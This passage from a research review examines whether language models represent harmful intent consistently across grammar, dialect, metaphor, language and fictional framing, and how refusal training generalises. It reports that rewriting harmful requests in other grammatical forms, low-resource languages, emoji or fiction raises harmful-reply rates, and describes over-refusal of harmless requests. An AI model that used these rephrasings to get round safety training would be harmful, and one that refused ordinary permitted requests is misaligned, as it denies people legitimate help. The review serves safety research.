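Changing only the grammar of a request is less likely to change its meaning. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on related topics, all originally written as commands. A language model rewrote each request in seven other forms, which differed in mood, tense or voice, or turned verbs into nouns. This is close to the fully crossed design, but it varies grammar instead of genre.

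They tested 16 models and gave each one ten attempts at every harmful request. Depending on the model, the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply was 15 to 71 percentage points higher when the requests were written in the form the model was most vulnerable to than when they were written as commands.

To test whether the models still represented the harm, Klerings and colleagues averaged the activations of all the tokens in a prompt at each layer. They used a score similar to Latent Guard's, which measured how much closer this average was to the average for harmful commands than to the average for harmless ones. They classified a prompt as harmful if its mean score over all layers was above zero. Accuracy was around 70% in every grammatical form, including commands, while the rate of harmful replies varied widely. They conclude that the models' internal representation of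 harmful intent is stable across surface forms.

This is better evidence than most, because the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones in topic and the cut-off came from commands alone. But 70% is only 20 points better than guessing, and the models' own refusals separated the same commands more accurately. Gemma-2-9B refused 90% of the harmful commands and 10% of the harmless ones, so labelling refused commands harmful and the rest harmless would be right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 87% for Apertus-8B and 82% for Qwen2.5-7B. The probe therefore misses information that affects the models' behaviour. The information it detects may be stable across grammatical forms while the rest is not.

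Accuracy can also hide a shift in the scores, because fewer false alarms can offset extra misses. The result is averaged over layers, so it does not test what the hypothesis predicts about depth.

The refusals of Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model, suggest that such a shift does happen in behaviour. The two forms in which it refused harmful requests most often (100% and 98%) were also the two in which it refused harmless ones most often (25% and 30%). In the other six, it refused 76% to 90% of the harmful requests and 8% to 17% of the harmless ones. The difference between the two rates was between 66 and 82 percentage points in all eight forms. The change of grammar seems to have made this model less likely to refuse in general, without greatly reducing its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

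A further experiment counts against a fully shared signal. Circuit breakers are a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent activations when it processes harmful content. In two models with this defence, harmful commands reliably triggered the circuit breakers, but harmful requests in the other forms mostly led to ordinary refusals. Klerings and colleagues suggest that the models may process these forms along different internal pathways. Alternatively, the defence may have learnt to respond mainly to commands.

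### Dialect, metaphor and framing across layers

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored harmful and harmless requests in several genres at each layer of the residual stream. Mohammad and Bayazıt do not break down their results by genre. Other studies cover parts of the question.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared activations for texts in Standard American English with activations for versions in other dialects. The activations were dissimilar at the input, quickly became similar in the intermediate layers and diverged again near the output. Other researchers found the same pattern for translations, so it probably applies to at least some changes of form within one language. However, texts altered with random noise had a similar profile, so the pattern does not show that the model handles dialects specially.

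*The Dialect Tax*, which did not study harm, also found that similar activations didn't guarantee similar performance. Of the rewrites that preserved meaning, those in African American Vernacular English had final-layer activations closest to the originals, yet the models answered them least accurately. A poem could likewise have activations close to those of its prose version while the model responds to it quite differently.

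Figurative language poses a harder problem than dialect, because the words no longer state the meaning directly. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) examined four adjectives with literal and metaphorical senses in Phi-2, a small model with 32 layers. It took the difference between the activations for the two senses and found the words closest to that difference. At layer 24, the metaphorical senses of "cold" and "heavy" pointed towards emotion, "sharp" towards social tone and "bright" towards intelligence. By that layer, the model therefore represented what each metaphor meant, and a harmfulness direction could in principle respond to that meaning. But these are familiar single-word metaphors, and an original metaphor that runs through a whole poem may be much harder to interpret.

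The results for the four adjectives showed no sign of a general marker for figurative language. But *The Geometry of Metaphor* (2026) found a small set of directions that encode whether language is metaphorical, and changing the activations along them made a model write more metaphorically or more literally. Both findings can be true if a model represents a metaphor's meaning separately from the fact that it is a metaphor. Neither paper tested whether figurative language changes a harmfulness score.

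The most direct evidence on this question comes from the study of self-harm posts by Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros. They examined their probes' errors at the best layer on the harder of their two collections. Most of the self-harm posts the probes missed used figurative language, discussed legal matters or news, or referred to popular culture. The false alarms were mainly posts about mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. The probes seem to have relied partly on crisis vocabulary, as the surface view would predict.

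The models in that study were small, and larger ones may interpret metaphors better. The researchers did not deliberately vary figurative language, so the missed posts may have differed from the others in other ways. Each probe was trained on only a few hundred posts, which may have included too few figurative examples for it to detect a signal that was present. Writing each post in both a literal and a figurative version would distinguish between these explanations.

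Farzam and colleagues came closest to measuring content and genre together at different depths in a model. They trained a small network to split the model's activations into one part that represents a prompt's goal and another that represents its framing, which is fictional in some prompts. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in each part the goal and the framing explained.

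In Llama-3-8B, the goal explained 0.37 of the variation in the goal part, and the framing explained 0.18. In the framing part, the framing explained 0.22 and the goal 0.18. The separation was therefore quite weak, especially in the framing part. One reason may be that not every goal in the set appears with every framing, so the framing partly predicts the goal.

The two signals were strongest at different layers, which Farzam and colleagues take as a sign that models process goal and framing along distinct pathways. They report these results only for the second half of each model's layers, so they could not compare them with the early layers, where form should matter most. The network also learnt to separate the two signals faster at layers near the output. This fits the idea that goal and framing become easier to tell apart with depth, although the researchers leave that idea for further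 work.

These results concern which goal a prompt has, and a model could distinguish hundreds of goals without representing any of them as harmful. The collection also contains each goal as a plain request, so researchers could compute a harmfulness direction from those requests and test it on the fictional versions at every layer. Farzam and colleagues did not report such a test.

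## What safety training attaches to

When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, they can show it only a limited set of examples. The model could learn to refuse whenever its internal signal of harm is strong, or to refuse requests that resemble the examples in wording or topic. Either way, it would behave much the same on new requests of the same kind. Only the first rule would carry over to a harmful request written as a poem or in a language missing from the examples, and only if the harm signal were strong there too.

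### Two hypotheses from 2023

*Jailbroken* (2023) attributed some safety failures to mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data is much larger and more varied than safety training data, so models learn to follow instructions in forms that safety training never covers, and they answer harmful requests in those forms as they would any other request. The paper gave encoded text as an example and advised caution about how far safety training extends to other languages.

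This account fits with models either failing to recognise harm or recognising it but failing to act on it. Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that models develop a shared understanding of many languages, while safety training stays tied to the languages of its examples.

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for this later training, so the researchers collected 1,000, with varied prompts and replies in one consistent style. The hypothesis concerns the style of the model's replies, so it doesn't explain which features of a request lead to a refusal.

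Later work kept part of this idea. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that the early experiments mostly tested chat-style replies, which need only cosmetic changes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that superficial knowledge accounts for much of what alignment adds, especially in safety, but not all of it. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), the hypothesis was originally stated so vaguely that supporters cited quite different kinds of evidence, such as how few examples were needed or how few parameters changed.

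*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) lists several signs that safety training is shallow, such as its concentration on the first few tokens of the reply. But *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that such evidence does not show that post-training affects only style. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that safety training changed features mostly in earlier layers, unlike training on the other tasks it studied. If the model had learnt only a new way to reply, we would expect changes near the output. Early changes could mean that the model processes harmful requests differently from the start, or that it has become more sensitive to particular words.

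### The harm signal before and after safety training

Safety training can attach refusal to a harm signal only if the model has one. Llorente-Saguer looked for this signal in one small model from each of four families, using three versions of each model: a base version with only pretraining, a version tuned to follow instructions, and a tuned version whose refusal direction other developers had removed by editing the weights.

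Harmful prompts were about equally easy to detect in all three versions. When the direction was adjusted to rank prompts well, the AUROC varied by at most 0.013 within a family. The refusal-removed versions stayed within 0.003 of the tuned ones. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the refusal mechanism, which is consistent with evidence that the signal remains after models are fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions.

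Llorente-Saguer also took the simple difference-of-averages direction from each base model and applied it to that model's tuned version. The last two columns give the share of harmful prompts detected at a cut-off that flags 1% of harmless ones.

| Family | Angle between base and tuned directions | AUROC, base direction | AUROC, own direction | Detected, base direction | Detected, own direction |
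|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 | 0.975 | 59.7% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 | 0.987 | 81.5% | 82.1% |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 | 0.988 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 | 0.979 | 17.5% | 75.1% |

In three families, tuning turned the direction by 17 to 39 degrees, and the original direction still worked well. In Gemma-3, tuning turned it by 73 degrees, and the original direction missed most harmful prompts at the strict cut-off. A new direction still separated the prompts in the tuned Gemma-3, so tuning had not destroyed the signal. Llorente-Saguer leaves open why this family differs.

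Every prompt in the experiment was in English and in plain style, so the results support a narrower claim than that models learn to recognise harm in pretraining and safety training only connects this recognition to refusal. Llorente-Saguer lists stylistically varied harm and other languages among the untested conditions where the signal is most likely to be fragile.

The direction also came from AdvBench and Alpaca, which a classifier can largely separate by counting how often each word appears. A base model could score well just by representing those words. The adjusted direction still separated harmful prompts in two other collections from Alpaca's prompts, with an average AUROC of about 0.96, so it wasn't specific to AdvBench's phrasing. It could still reflect features typical of harmful collections in general.

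### Harmfulness directions during training

One way to estimate how much of such a signal comes from wording is to look for it in an untrained model. In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi tracked harmfulness directions across 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, from its random starting weights to the finished chat model. Their work is a forum post from a research training programme, and they describe it as exploratory. It covers one model and mostly one layer, so it is suggestive at best.

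One study computed directions for seven kinds of harm, with Alpaca as the harmless data. The AUROC was already very high at the start of training, when the model's weights were random. A model with random weights cannot represent harm, so the directions must have separated the prompts by their tokens. This weakens the evidence from base models, since a model can reach a high AUROC on such data without having learned anything.

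Harder tests gave more believable results. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, the early AUROC fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. Pace and colleagues also used the cleaned prompts from *False Sense of Security*, which keep the form of harmful requests but not the harm. The untrained model scored near chance on these prompts, and the AUROC broadly rose with training. The model seems to have learnt something beyond wording, and part of that learning came before any safety training.

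Pace and colleagues tested whether the finished model responds to these early directions by adding them to its activations. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards changed the refusal rate modestly and in the expected way. Directions from after pretraining had a much stronger effect. This suggests that safety training attached refusal at least partly to an existing signal, and then changed that signal or made the model more sensitive to it.

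Pushing activations towards harm could make the model refuse almost everything, but pushing them away lowered refusals only modestly from the original 31%. Harmfulness may therefore be only one of the things that trigger refusal, as we would expect if there are two separate signals.

The harmfulness direction changed most during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example replies. That change largely persisted through the next stage, when the model learns to prefer some replies over others. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* reports that safety-related values in the same model rose in the first stage and fell in the second, mostly because the model became less inclined to refuse. Together, the two studies suggest that a model's readiness to refuse can change while its harmfulness direction stays much the same. However, Pace and colleagues chose their layer by how well it worked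 in the finished model, which may make the later stages look more stable than they are.

### What the refusal examples teach

A model with a usable harm signal may still learn to refuse for other reasons. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of training examples. GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from each harmful training request and kept the rest. For example, a request about stealing documents from an office became one about retrieving them legally. GPT-4o then rewrote the results in three steps, each less similar to the original.

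The table shows how often a Llama 3 model refused these harmless requests. The model was a community version that rarely refused anything before training.

| Harmless test requests | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Also paraphrased | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
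| Only the general request kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

A model trained only on refusals may simply refuse everything, so its results are not very informative. The last column is more useful. Paraphrasing barely changed the refusal rate, which fell mainly when the rewrites dropped some of the content. The model had evidently learned to associate refusal with the topic and situation of its examples, not only their exact words. But the paraphrases kept most of the important nouns. A poem that replaced them with metaphors would remove this cue, along with the explicit vocabulary that seemed to matter in verse.

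Xue and colleagues then trained the model with 248 harmless examples built from the harmful ones, in place of about 22,000 from Alpaca. Refusals of school maths problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%, and refusals on a benchmark of harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. But the share of harmful requests that got past the model on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Matched examples therefore helped the model distinguish harm from features that usually accompany it, just as they help probes. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because a model that refuses nearly every maths problem has a more general fault than linking refusal to a few topics.

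### How far refusal training carries across languages

Languages provide a fairly clean test, since researchers can train a model to refuse in one and measure refusals in another. In *LASA*, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on English, Chinese and Korean with KTO, an ordinary method that learns from replies labelled good or bad. The success rate of harmful requests fell in three languages that were not in the training data, from 17% to 5% in Thai, from 52% to 28% in Bengali and from 86% to 73% in Swahili.

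If refusal were tied only to the words of the training languages, training should have made little difference in Thai. These results make more sense if refusal attaches partly to a signal shared across languages but weaker in those the model knows less well. A general increase in refusals could also lower all three rates, and ruling that out would require testing harmless prompts in each language.

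*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that English-only training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same kinds of harm. Transfer was better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech, but these share vocabulary as well as meaning, so the better transfer could come from either. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) found that the sets of neurons that matter for safety in each language overlapped strongly among high-resource languages but only weakly for low-resource ones. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) also qualifies the assumption that a model's representation of safety is separable from its representation of the language.

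### Training for the same behaviour in every form

Several methods try to make refusal independent of form by training on different versions of the same request. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, paired plain harmful requests that a model refused with disguised versions that it answered. They compared two objectives. Output consistency trains the model to give the disguised prompt the reply it originally gave to the plain one. Activation consistency trains it to process the two prompts alike, by minimising

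loss = average of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h₀ is an activation in the original model, and the average covers all layers and the shared tokens at the end of both prompts. Training on all tokens had been unstable.

The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial Google model, on disguises that included some not used in training.

| Training | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
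|---|---|---|
| Activation consistency | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Output consistency | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Output consistency prevented far more failures but made the model refuse more harmless requests. The harmless test prompts looked harmful, so the refusal rates on them don't describe ordinary use.

In a separate experiment, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B not to give in to a user's mistaken opinion. Training for consistent outputs improved the model's behaviour, but its activations for the paired prompts moved further apart. A model can therefore learn to respond the same way to two forms of a prompt without representing them more similarly. Equal refusal rates for prose and verse would not, on their own, show that refusal depends on a shared harm signal.

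The disguises surrounded a request with other text, and the study did not compare languages. A poem and its prose version may share no final words. Activation consistency would then apply only to the template tokens, though refusal seems to form there.

### Making translations share a direction

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, applied a consistency objective to translations. Their method takes the last token's activation for a prompt in each language, passes it through a learnt linear map and scales the result to length 1. The vectors become the columns of a matrix. If they all lie along one line, the matrix has only one singular value above zero, where singular values measure how far the columns extend in independent directions. The extra penalty in training is

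penalty = −log( exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ exp(σⱼ/τ) )

where σ₁ is the largest singular value, the sum covers all of them, and τ controls how sharply the penalty favours the largest.

For two languages whose vectors have cosine similarity c ≥ 0, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). With τ = 1, vectors at right angles give two singular values of 1 and a penalty of 0.69, while identical vectors give 1.41 and 0 and a penalty of 0.22. The penalty does not measure harm. The model learns what to refuse from ordinary preference training in English, and the penalty is meant to make it refuse the same requests in the other languages.

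The table shows the percentage of replies that a safety test counted as safe.

| Model and language | Original | English preference training | With the consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 93.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 53.3 | 70.6 | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 6.1 | 7.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Kurdish | 12.2 | 17.2 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Swahili | 94.4 | 90.9 | 95.6 |
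| Gemma-2-9B, Kurdish | 18.9 | 16.6 | 95.0 |

English training alone barely made Qwen safer in Swahili, while the penalty brought safety in every language close to the level in English. Training included prompts in all these languages, but no replies in them. In five languages not used in training, the average success rate of harmful requests in Qwen fell from 8.1% to 3.6% with English training and to 0.5% with the penalty. These five are an easier test, because Qwen was already much safer in them than in Swahili or Kurdish.

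The exact percentages warrant some caution. Under another method in the same comparison, 4.4% of Qwen's Swahili replies were safe on the first test, but only 0.3% of harmful Swahili requests succeeded on the second. Many replies may have been neither clear refusals nor harmful answers. Both tests also reward refusing, and Bu and colleagues measured general ability with multiple-choice questions, which would not reveal new refusals of harmless requests.

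*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* trains on a different quantity, the gap between English and another language in how far apart the model represents harmful and harmless prompts. It reports attack success rates near zero in low-resource languages. This objective refers to harm, but as with HARC, a model trained on it may learn to recognise harm better as well as to act on that recognition.

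### Reading harm from the middle layers

Yang and colleagues had the model base its replies partly on their middle-layer harm classifier, rather than making translations more alike. In Qwen2.5-7B, this lowered the success rate of harmful requests in Swahili from 56% to 13% on one benchmark and from 86% to 25% on another. The best ordinary training method on the same three languages lowered it to 44% and 56%. The classifier's accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on Swahili general-knowledge questions, then levelled off. The method therefore depends on how well the model understands the language, as one would expect if the classifier responds to meaning.

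Yang and colleagues got their worst results near the input and output, whereas Bu and colleagues found that safety improved most when they applied their penalty to the deepest layers. These findings are compatible because the classifier in *LASA* needs a layer where languages already share a representation of harm, while Bu and colleagues' penalty creates a shared representation. Applying the penalty at the last layer can also change every layer before it. However, scores on multilingual knowledge questions were better when they applied it in the middle-to-late layers.

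*LASA* tested its method on only one thing like a new style, which was emoji. For requests whose meaning the model had to infer, training reduced the attack success rate from 33% to 11%, but ORPO, an ordinary preference method that doesn't target a particular layer, reduced it to 4%. Tying refusal to the middle layers helped with unfamiliar languages but gave no advantage where the harm was only implied, as it often would be in a poem.

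### Training on reasons

Another approach is to change what the model learns to write when it refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split each refusal in a training set into a stock phrase, such as an apology, and the reason that follows it, then trained four base models on different combinations of the two. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the average over four benchmarks of harder or disguised requests.

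| Training replies contain | Safe XSTest questions answered | AdvBench requests answered | Harder or disguised requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 3% | 25% |
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 20% |

Dropping the stock phrase nearly doubled the share of safe questions the model answered and reduced safety only slightly on these tests. On another set of harmful requests, the model's compliance rose from 2% to 6%. When the reasons named the specific act in the request, the model answered 80% of the safe questions.

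Kim and Kim conclude that stock phrases make models rely on superficial cues. A model can learn to answer an alarming word with the same apology each time, but it has to work out what a request is for to explain what is wrong with it. Still, the models in the study learn to give reasons in their replies, which differs from reasoning about safety rules before replying. The study also did not systematically vary language or genre.

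Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, trained on reasoning that comes before the answer. Translating this reasoning during safety training worked better than training only in English, often even on English tests. This is weak evidence from a five-week course project, but it suggests that what a model learns from English reasoning does not automatically transfer to other languages.

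Studies of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, suggest which changes safety training can survive. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train models to respect limits on their actions. The models still committed fewer violations when the researchers reworded the limits, and when they changed the names, documents and tools in a scenario but kept its rules. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports that models imitated safe and unsafe agents about equally well on familiar tasks, but that safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new ones. Safety training may therefore survive a change of wording better than a change of task, and rewriting a request as a story can change both.
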